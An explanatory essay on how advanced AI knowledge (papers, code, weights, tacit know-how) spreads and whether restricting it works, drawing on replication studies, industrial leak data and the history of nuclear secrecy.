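# How advanced AI knowledge spreads, and who ends up with it

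## Kinds of AI knowledge and the routes by which they spread

Developers create artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots through a process called training. They write a program, feed it a large body of data and run it on specialised chips, often thousands of them. The chips adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the program performs well. During this process, the developer's staff learn which methods work, how to prepare the data and how to rescue a training run that has gone wrong. Diffusion is the spread of this knowledge, and of the products made with it, from those who first have it to rivals, governments, companies and private individuals.

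Much AI knowledge spreads by custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes a field with the habits of a science. Researchers publish a paper at a conference, and their colleagues expect them to post the code too, and often the trained model, so that others can check the result. Unlike a zoologist's paper, which only describes an animal, a posted model gives others a working system. Papers, code and models are so often released together that it is easy to speak of them as one thing.

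Suppose a company finds a new training method that brings a language model to a given level of skill in mathematics with a quarter of the usual computing power, or compute. Seven things could then reach outsiders.

| What spreads | What a recipient can do with it | What else the recipient needs | Can the company take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The news that the method works | Decide that the search is worth paying for | The method itself, and all that goes with it | No |
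| The written idea | Try to rebuild the method | Skilled staff, data, compute, the missing details | No |
| Code | Run the training procedure, or change it | Data, compute, staff | No, once others have copies |
| Data | Train another model on it | Code, compute, staff | No, once others have copies |
| Weights | Run the finished model and alter it | Enough hardware, and staff to operate it | No, once others have copies |
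| Hosted access | Use the model within the provider's limits | An account and the fee | Yes, but the user keeps the answers already received |
| Tacit knowledge (know-how learned by practice) | Get the method to work, and repair it when it fails | Data and compute | No, though it fades if nobody practises it |

Someone can have almost any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a person who has a model's weights may not know how the company produced them, and a person who has read the paper may never get the method to work.

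### From the news to a working method

Merely learning that a method works changes what a rival does. A rival who doubts that a method can work will read each failed experiment as a reason to stop. The sociologist Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, quotes a physicist on the patience it took to start an early helium-neon laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Collins argues that the surer a second group is that a result is genuine, the longer it will keep trying. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they disclosed very little else and kept their methods secret.

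A written idea helps the recipient more, but is often not enough to reproduce the result. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model it had taught to reason at length by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that reach right answers more likely. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, applied the standard version of the algorithm to a base model that DeepSeek had also used. The resulting model scored 30 on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, compared with DeepSeek's 47.

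The gap lay in details, and one of them is easy to state. For each question the algorithm collects a group of answers and gives answer $i$ the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer. If every answer in the group is right, or every one is wrong, then each reward equals the mean, the credit is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, a growing part of each batch goes to waste. The team's remedy was to throw such questions out and draw new ones until the batch was full, which took the score from 42 to 50. Four earlier changes, among them gentler treatment of answers that ran too long, had brought it from 30 to 42. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. It found its own way past DeepSeek's score, which does not prove that it found DeepSeek's way. And because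 it published its code and data, the next group could skip the search.

Details like these fit in a paragraph once somebody has them, but other know-how is hard to write down. Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, set down in formulas, diagrams or instructions. In his main case, a group at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, go on vibrating for an exceptionally long time. Western laboratories that tried to repeat the measurement fell short by a factor of about eight. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and a Moscow physicist spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He came back the next summer, and after another week the Glasgow group measured a level that only Moscow had reached before. The group had learned some technique from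 him, such as hanging the crystal from a shorter thread. They had also learned patience, since he would go on varying the set-up for days when they would have accepted a morning's result.

Knowing what to ignore is part of the same skill. An earlier study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser from Canada. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, but an American laboratory built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

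Such knowledge can also disappear. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft.

Know-how is probably easier to recover without personal contact in software than in work with crystals, because many of a program's faults show up as soon as someone runs it. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the decisions that a machine-learning paper leaves out by what it takes to recover them. Some become clear from the code of the papers it cites, some only from running one's own attempt and watching it fail, and some only from habits common to many programs across the field. The team built an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, running programs as it goes) to use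 all three. Across 40 recent papers, the performance of its programs differed from that of the official ones by about 10% on average, which is a good result for recovering know-how without meeting anyone. But the paper defines tacit knowledge as whatever an agent can recover from these sources, and the sources are public code. If the imagined company and its closest rivals all keep their code private, there is much less to recover it from.

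A recipient who has the code, data and weights can skip much of this reconstruction. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, and asked them to reproduce one result from each. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose researchers had released code, data and weights. It succeeded on 27% of those without weights, where it had to train the model first, and on 15% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, so differences between the papers themselves may explain some of the gap.

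The failures are harder to explain when the agents had everything they needed. Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so compute was not the obstacle. The most common error was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The Glasgow physicists also had to learn not to stop too early. None of the four agents ran on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, and scores of this kind go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that scores on a test built from machine-learning competitions rose from 17% to 64% in sixteen months. Stronger agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still fell well short of full marks on the replication tasks in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), although they had only an hour and a single chip for each task.

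### Open weights, open source and hosted access

A model has open weights when the company that made it posts the weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek did this with R1, under a licence that permits commercial use. Anyone with the hardware can run the model, train it further and build products on it without asking. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the example set-up in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) spreads it over 16 data-centre chips, though DeepSeek also released smaller models that need far less hardware. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) add in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what.

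Many people call such models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term for less. Its definition of open-source AI demands four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these real, a developer must supply three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights
- the complete source code used to train and run the system
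- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item allows a developer who cannot lawfully share some of the data to describe it instead. Weights alone still do not qualify, and the Initiative accepts the phrase "open source weights" only if the code and the data information are released too.

R1 falls short by this measure. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) lists what DeepSeek held back, including the training datasets and the code for the later stages of training. In its own paper, DeepSeek promised some of the data but gave only a placeholder, "xxx", for the web address. Meta's Llama models also fail the definition, according to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, counts as open source. The engineer Stephen Pimentel, writing in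 The Blaze (2026), observes that OLMo ranks first for openness but near the bottom for capability, and that the strongest downloadable models mostly come without their training data and code. Those omissions hardly matter to somebody who wants to use a model, but they matter a lot to somebody who wants to learn how to make one.

Hosted access gives away less than open weights. The model stays on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor, limit or end their use. A provider can also offer selective access, admitting only chosen users. Kembery and colleagues break any such arrangement into which parts of the model a developer shares, what people may do with them, and which groups may do it. Additional training can also stay reversible if the customer does it through the provider's interface and never holds the weights. The provider's control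 is incomplete, however, because a user who can see one part of a system may be able to work out something about another.

### Compute as the necessary complement

Copying a file or a paper costs almost nothing, and the first holder keeps the original. Governments may be able to stop hardware from crossing a border even when they cannot stop ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, and an inspector can count the machines.

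How much this matters depends on what has spread and on the scale of the result. Salunkhe and colleagues looked for the cheapest experiment that would support each paper's claim, and capped the work at 96 hours on one advanced chip, which costs less than $200 at the $2 an hour they assume. For results of that size, a recipient lacks little besides the knowledge. But a rival with the paper, code and data for the imagined company's method would still need a quarter of the compute of a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. A rival with the weights would need only enough chips to run the model, and a customer with hosted access would need none, because the provider's fee covers them.

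### The routes

Knowledge and its products reach new holders in six main ways:

- Publication puts the written idea, and sometimes the code, data and weights, in front of anyone who looks.
- Independent discovery involves no transfer at all, as when OpenAI and Anthropic separately found their cryptographic weaknesses.
- In deliberate replication a group sets out to rebuild a known result, as Open-R1, TinyZero and other projects described in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) did after DeepSeek released R1.
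- Staff who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that hosted access alone can pass on some of a model's abilities.
- Leaks and theft can carry anything that an insider or an intruder manages to copy, weights included.

### What "the knowledge is out" can mean

The phrase can be true of one kind of knowledge in the table and false of another. After the cryptography announcement, the news was public but the methods were not. R1's weights and a description of its training were public, but a capable team working from the description still fell 17 points short. If the imagined company sells its model as a hosted service and publishes nothing, its customers have the ability but its rivals lack the method. If it publishes everything, a university without the chips has the method but still cannot train a frontier model.

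A claim about diffusion has to name what is spreading. Whether it spreads, how fast, and to whom are separate questions. Collins traced the spread of a Canadian gas laser. Its inventors had it running in 1968, military classification kept it secret for two years, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were building one. Articles about the laser were publicly available, but Collins met nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in somebody from one. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy, could not get it to work, and gave up.

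## The argument that knowledge spreads whatever the policy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Later that year two master's students at Brown University built their own version and posted it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, which, if true, would mean that withholding the weights was futile.

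People make the same argument about many technologies. In full, it runs like this:

1. Other groups are close to the same discovery.
2. Once one group succeeds, its success tells the others that the thing can be done.
3. Whatever the first group tries to keep secret will leak.
4. Nobody can recall knowledge once others have copied it.
5. So restricting knowledge changes little.

There is good evidence for each of the first four, but the fifth still doesn't follow from them.

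### Others are close to the same discovery

The classic evidence is a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time, which the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The technology writer Kelly (2010) says their search covered 1420 to 1901, and quotes some of the cases. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad was not inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

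In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) stated the general hypothesis that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had gone further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that only discoveries made once need a special explanation. He could point to Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. This stronger claim is hard to refute, because when a discovery has only one discoverer, one can always suppose that something stopped the others. Even Kelly, who believes in inevitability, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require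 rerunning history.

Another weakness of the list is that it contains only successes. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, Clancy objects that such lists show that several people can have the same idea but not how often they do. He looks for studies that tried to measure the frequency. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten at some point in a project was about 2.5%. A later study put the figure at 2.9% in structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein models in one database before publication.

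Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. Suppose there is a probability $p$ in any year that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

which is 67% if $p$ is 2% and 54% if $p$ is 3%. On these figures most abandoned ideas would stay undiscovered for two decades.

Episodes in which politics cut scientists off from each other support the same conclusion. In the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. A problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Cold War he took it to a Soviet colleague, and it turned out that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

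However, Clancy points out that the calculation treats all ideas alike. He concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. Any AI developer can see that a cheaper way to train a large model would be valuable, and many well-funded groups are looking for one, so Merton's second condition holds. The premise is probably strong for the advances that governments and companies most want to restrict, but it is weak for an odd idea that nobody else is pursuing.

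Even for the big ideas, near-simultaneous discoverers are not a fair sample of the people who might receive the knowledge, because they are the ones who were able to discover it. By one count that Kelly cites, twenty-three people invented an incandescent bulb before Edison. This shows how close the leading inventors were to one another, but not how close anyone else was. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they are two of the best-equipped AI developers in the world, so this is poor evidence that a criminal gang was close behind. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this inference when they discuss disinformation. A government may employ researchers who could reach a result alone, but many other would-be users have less talent and less compute.

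"At the same time" is also a loose phrase. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, in most of the 148 cases the discoveries fell within the same decade. Ten years is a short gap in the history of the steamboat but a long one in AI, where GPT-2 did not exist ten years ago.

### A success tells rivals what is possible

The laser physicists whom Collins studied persisted longer once they knew that somebody had succeeded. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. One lab makes a breakthrough, and the others realise they can do it too and put great effort into reproducing it. The essay's best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival,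 RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as the paper that explained AlphaFold 2 in detail. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

The RoseTTAFold team knew more than the fact that AlphaFold 2 had succeeded, though. It did not have the program's exact architecture or training methods, but it knew the broad design, including which kinds of component the program used and how they fitted together. It is therefore hard to tell how much news of the success alone would have helped.

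A more serious objection is that knowing something can be done does not provide the resources to do it. In an essay, Epoch AI considers developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Even if such a developer understood a new method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months to run its own training, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can also copy from the followers, and more easily if the followers publish. Epoch AI therefore concludes that copying probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

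The first developer also has some control over whether rivals learn that a method works. Rivals learn this when the developer announces the method or sells something that could not exist without it. A company that uses a new training method only in-house, and says nothing about it, gives them much less evidence.

### Secrets leak

How long does a company's secret last? The economist Mansfield noted in 1985 that nobody had studied the question systematically. He obtained data from a random sample of 100 American firms that did a great deal of research, spread over thirteen manufacturing industries. His study covered two kinds of information:

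- A firm's decision to develop a new product or process was generally in rivals' hands within about 12 to 18 months.
- The detailed nature and working of the product or process generally leaked within about a year.

The details appear to leak faster than the decision because the time they take is counted from when the product has been developed. If a firm spent three years on a new machine, its rivals would typically learn of the project halfway through and understand the machine about a year after it was finished.

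Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, analysed a 2014 survey that put similar questions to small and medium-sized firms in Flanders. Of 423 firms that did research, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors. The 82 firms that could say how long this took gave an average of about 15 months, so thirty years of email and the web had apparently not changed the speed of leaks.

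These numbers are less reliable than they look. In trial interviews for the Flemish survey, firms could easily say whether a secret had leaked but struggled to estimate even roughly how fast, and Mansfield's results depend on estimates of the same kind. A firm can't report a leak it never noticed, so the true share may be above 65%. But about a third of the firms reported no leaks, which counts against the claim that secrets always leak.

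Rivals that have the information also can't necessarily use it right away. Of the Flemish firms, 46% said that someone had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years, on average 19 months after launch. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises an earlier study of 48 new products, in which imitators needed on average 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of the money. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. Wide use took even longer, and in coal, steel, railways and brewing it was generally more than ten years before all the major American firms began using an important new technique.

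Knowledge appears to spread more slowly when measured by citations than in Mansfield's interviews. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common lag before one firm's work cites another's is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The two measures are compatible, since a firm may hear of a finding long before it builds on it and writes up the result.

In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes how engineers obtain unpublished know-how by asking other specialists, and those most likely to have it work for competitors that make similar products. The economist Fadeev finds that firms also deliberately share knowledge with a limited set of suppliers and customers. In both cases the knowledge goes first to people who already have dealings with the firm or its staff, so a group with no contacts in the industry has nobody to ask.

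So the average industrial secret lasts about a year against close competitors. The rapid rise in agents' test scores suggests that a year is a long time in AI.

### Copied knowledge cannot be recalled

This premise is the hardest to dispute, at least for papers, code and weights, but it is an odd one to use in an argument against restriction. A developer can publish a withheld method later but cannot withdraw a published one. American patent secrecy in the Second World War illustrates the difference. From 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret, and it issued more than 11,000 such orders. When the war ended, it cancelled nearly all of them at once, effective 30 November 1945, but it could not have made the inventions secret again if they had already been published. If a developer is unsure whether a method is dangerous, the fourth premise is a reason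 to wait, and the remaining question is how much harm the delay would do.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of those orders. He left out the patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret after the war. The rest covered subjects as different as radar and synthetic materials. He searched other patents and the wider literature for new technical terms from the titles of the secret patents, and found that they appeared only rarely until the war was over. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had been secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Firms that had received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960.

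If restriction changed little, neither the silence nor the damage should have occurred. But Gross measured only what reached the public record, and a German laboratory could have known about a device that no American journal mentioned. The orders were also backed by criminal law, with up to two years in prison for disclosure, a penalty no AI company can threaten on its own.

### From "eventually, to someone" to "soon, to everyone"

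The evidence for the premises is about the most capable groups. Multiple discovery involves people working at the edge of a field, news of success helps those with the means to act on it, and leaks go first to close competitors. The conclusion that restriction changes little follows only if everyone else also gets the knowledge, and soon enough that the delay doesn't matter.

A small calculation shows how much that assumption adds. Suppose one group has found a new method, and nine others are looking for it. Each of the nine has a 30% chance of finding it within a year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does so is

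$$1 - 0.7^9 \approx 96\%$$

but the chance for any particular group is still 30%, and the average wait for that group is more than three years. The chance that all nine succeed within the year is about two in a hundred thousand. "Somebody else will have this in a year" is then nearly certain, while "the group that worries us will have it in a year" is probably false.

Real groups are not independent. If one of the nine succeeds and talks, the others become more likely to succeed, so the second and third premises strengthen the first. But this does little to help a tenth group that has no compute and no contacts. That group may have almost no chance of finding the method itself, and may depend entirely on someone else's decision to publish.

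### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often apply this argument to their own work, saying that holding back a paper achieves nothing because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this consideration when deciding whether to publish. They should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than estimate the effect of their own choice.

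The nine groups show why this is a good question. Suppose each would publish the method as soon as it found it. The first group can then reason correctly that its silence lowers the chance of publication within a year only from 100% to 96%. Every other group that finds the method can reason the same way, so the method gets published. Each group's restraint would hardly matter, but only because the others reasoned as it did. If all ten followed a rule of restraint, nobody would publish.

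The rule is harder to apply when some groups won't follow it. If one of the nine ignores it, the chance that this group finds and publishes the method within the year is 30%. The chance that at least one group does so is 66% if three ignore the rule and 83% if five do. A rule that most of a field follows can therefore still be worth having, although the first few groups to break it add most of the risk. A researcher who knows that half the field will publish regardless has to consider which rule would be best if everyone obeyed it, what restraint would achieve among those who would join her, and what they would give up. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is more useful to a conference or a group of companies drawing up a common policy than to one laboratory facing a foreign rival.

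The reply excludes only other researchers' decisions to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe still count the chance that a would-be attacker discovers the knowledge alone or gets it from another attacker, because a field's publication rule does not bind attackers.

Two Brown students rebuilt GPT-2 and then posted their model. They showed that people with modest standing in the field could build it, and anyone judging OpenAI's policy had to take that into account. Posting the model also made it available to people who could not have built one. But the students chose to post it, and a rule of restraint for the whole field would have covered that choice, so the release isn't evidence that such a rule is futile.

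A researcher who considers the question may well want the whole field to publish, since most research does far more good than harm and defenders read papers too.

### A method that halves the cost of training

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train any model with half the compute. It can publish the method now or keep it secret for a year. The table compares the inventor, a rival with the same budget, and a small developer with a tenth of that budget. It shows how much compute each has for the year and how much the old method would need to produce the same results.

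| Developer | Compute budget | Worth if the inventor publishes | Worth if the inventor holds the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Equal rival | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Small developer | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

Publishing the method doubles what everyone can do, so their relative positions don't change. If the inventor keeps the method secret, it can do twice as much as its rival and twenty times as much as the small developer.

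Now suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $150 million to train by the old method. The rival can already afford that, so secrecy won't keep the ability from the rival. The small developer can afford the model only if publication cuts the cost to $75 million, so secrecy keeps the model out of its reach for now. But if the small developer's budget grows by half each year, it will have $150 million next year and can train the model by the old method. Secrecy therefore delays the small developer by at most a year, and by somewhat less if it would have needed months to make a published method work.

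The method may not stay secret for the whole year. Going by Mansfield's figures, the rival would probably learn the details around the time the hold ends, or perhaps sooner if the inventor sells a model so cheaply that others guess why. The small developer would probably learn later because it has fewer contacts at the inventor's laboratory. But if the rival worked out the method in month nine and published it, the hold would end for both the rival and the small developer.

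Keeping the method secret also prevents outside researchers from improving on it, and one of them might have found a way to halve the cost again. The inventor may still think the year of secrecy is worth it for commercial reasons. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cite studies of the aircraft and semiconductor industries in which lead time and production experience were the main ways to profit from an innovation.

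In the example, all three developers have the method after two years whatever the inventor chose, and the inevitability argument is right to that extent. When many well-equipped groups want a result and a product on the market shows that it can be achieved, nobody should count on keeping the method from the leading developers for long. Nor should anyone publish a method assuming they can take it back later. But the decision to withhold the method still determined whether the small developer could train a dangerous model that year. Anyone who says a restriction is pointless should be able to say which groups would have had the knowledge anyway, and when.

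## What secrecy achieved in nuclear weapons and cryptography

Governments have used powers that no AI company has to keep technologies secret. The United States executed two people in 1953 for atomic espionage, and eighty years after the first atomic bomb, about nine countries have nuclear weapons. A British intelligence agency hid for more than twenty years that its staff had invented a new kind of cryptography. Academics published the same kind of cryptography within a few years of its secret invention, and most security on the internet now depends on it. The bomb's secrets also got out, so secrecy alone does not explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

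### What the spies were worth

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Its explosive is either plutonium or a form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal, and making enough of either requires industrial-scale production. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first bombs during the Second World War, tried to hide its work from everyone. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, this secrecy worked against Germany and Japan, which heard only rumours. It is unclear how much that mattered, since Germany had decided early on not to attempt a full bomb programme.

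Secrecy failed to keep the design of the atomic bomb from Soviet spies. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that security officers listened to phone lines and read mail at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but never caught a spy there. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The secrecy was also a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

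For years the Soviet Union did little with what it learned about the bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian recounts that a British report showing a bomb to be feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and that nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Even in May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more people at its main laboratory. The United States then revealed the most useful fact about the bomb, that it worked, by dropping one on Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the project had more than 600,000 people working on it, about half of them looking for or mining uranium.

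Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are rough. OSTI puts it at 12 to 18 months at least. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises Holloway's estimate as "months or even years". But Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said that his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments (quoted in MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*).

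These statements are compatible if design was only one of the things that took time. A test needs both a working design and enough plutonium, so it has to wait for the slower of the two:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{design}},\ T_{\text{material}})$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose that producing the plutonium takes four years, and that stolen documents cut the design work, done at the same time, from five years to three. The test then comes after four years instead of five, so saving two years of design work brings the bomb forward by only one. The actual effect is harder to calculate, because spies also passed on information about producing the material.

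The Soviet Union's main difficulty was getting uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly obtained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its own supply would come from. Khariton had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town that spring, and the Soviet project's scientific director estimated that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

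The shortage also misled forecasters. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Several physicists who knew fewer secrets guessed about five or six years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves had identified the right obstacles, but Gordin argues that he did not account for Stalin's ability to overcome them by diverting resources from the rest of the economy. Uranium, which most people had thought rare, also turned out to be reasonably plentiful once governments searched for it. Gordin thinks that people who forecast advanced AI face a similar problem, except that companies now hold the secrets.

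### Classifying what anyone can work out

After the war, Congress tried to protect the remaining nuclear secrets with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act restricted all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, and about the production of their explosive material, until officials chose to release it. This rule is called "born secret" because it covers an idea from the moment someone has it, whether that person works in a weapons laboratory or put the idea together in a public library. No court has settled whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

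In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. Morland had worked out the principle from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred publication. During the appeal, other people published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article.

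MacKenzie thinks the lawsuit backfired because it drew attention to Morland's article and in effect confirmed some of his guesses. People who work from public sources often cannot tell their good guesses from their bad ones, so an official objection is informative. The case also turned the hunt for such information into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

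It is hard to identify any harm that followed. Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, and any other country would have needed an atomic bomb first.

In 1964 Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design an atomic bomb from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records. Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read only unclassified literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing so that its members' reactions couldn't give them hints.

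They chose the harder of the two designs the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem. By the spring of 1967 they had a final design, and they judged it credible without a test. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". They said the explosion would have been on the scale of Hiroshima.

So secrecy had not kept the design of a basic atomic bomb from three able beginners. This is weaker than saying that anyone could have had a bomb, for several reasons:

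- Nobody built the weapon. The physicists' report estimated $60 million for the plants to make the plutonium, with several hundred people to run them.
- The three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not.
- They started with the knowledge that a bomb was possible, and with two decades of literature that the wartime scientists had lacked.
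- They did not learn whether their design could work until after their last briefing at Livermore. A real small country would have had no Frank to ask.

Before releasing the report, the censors removed its list of the public sources the physicists had used, which suggests they understood that finding the right material is part of the work.

### Whether the craft can be lost

Designing a weapon on paper is different from making one. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the designers' craft could be lost, and suggest that a break of perhaps two generations might be enough. MacKenzie gives three kinds of evidence that making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge.

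In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Most of the relevant physics was in place by the spring of 1943, but the laboratory's technical staff still grew to around 3,000 because practical problems of materials and manufacture proved much harder than anyone had expected.

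MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, who said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. They considered a computer's prediction of an explosion's size pretty good if it came within 25% of the actual size. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he could not.

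The remaining evidence comes from the countries that followed the United States.

| Programme | Start | First test | What it had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Fuchs's description, but no contact with the designers |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No design to copy, as far as anyone knows |
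| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little about the weapon itself |

The Soviet Union and Britain had designs to work from, but neither built a bomb much faster than the United States had. The British team wrote a manual from memory and hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They planned for fewer than 400 staff across all atomic energy research and ended up with more than 5,000. The Livermore laboratory had access to the Los Alamos documents, but its first two tests in 1953 failed, and one left the tower that held the bomb standing.

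There are several objections to this argument, many of which MacKenzie raises himself. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to insist that calculation could not replace experience. They also worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter more than in simpler ones. Livermore failed with designs that it had deliberately made unlike those of Los Alamos. The dates in the table combine the time needed to design a weapon with the time needed to make its explosive, and the programmes had very different resources. The strongest objection is that the first test of every foreign programme seems to have succeeded, even when the programme had no contact with experienced designers.

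A later generation would already know that the bomb was possible, and it could draw on skills that nuclear power stations and other industries had kept up. Nobody knows whether a group that wanted only a crude weapon could build one with much less skill.

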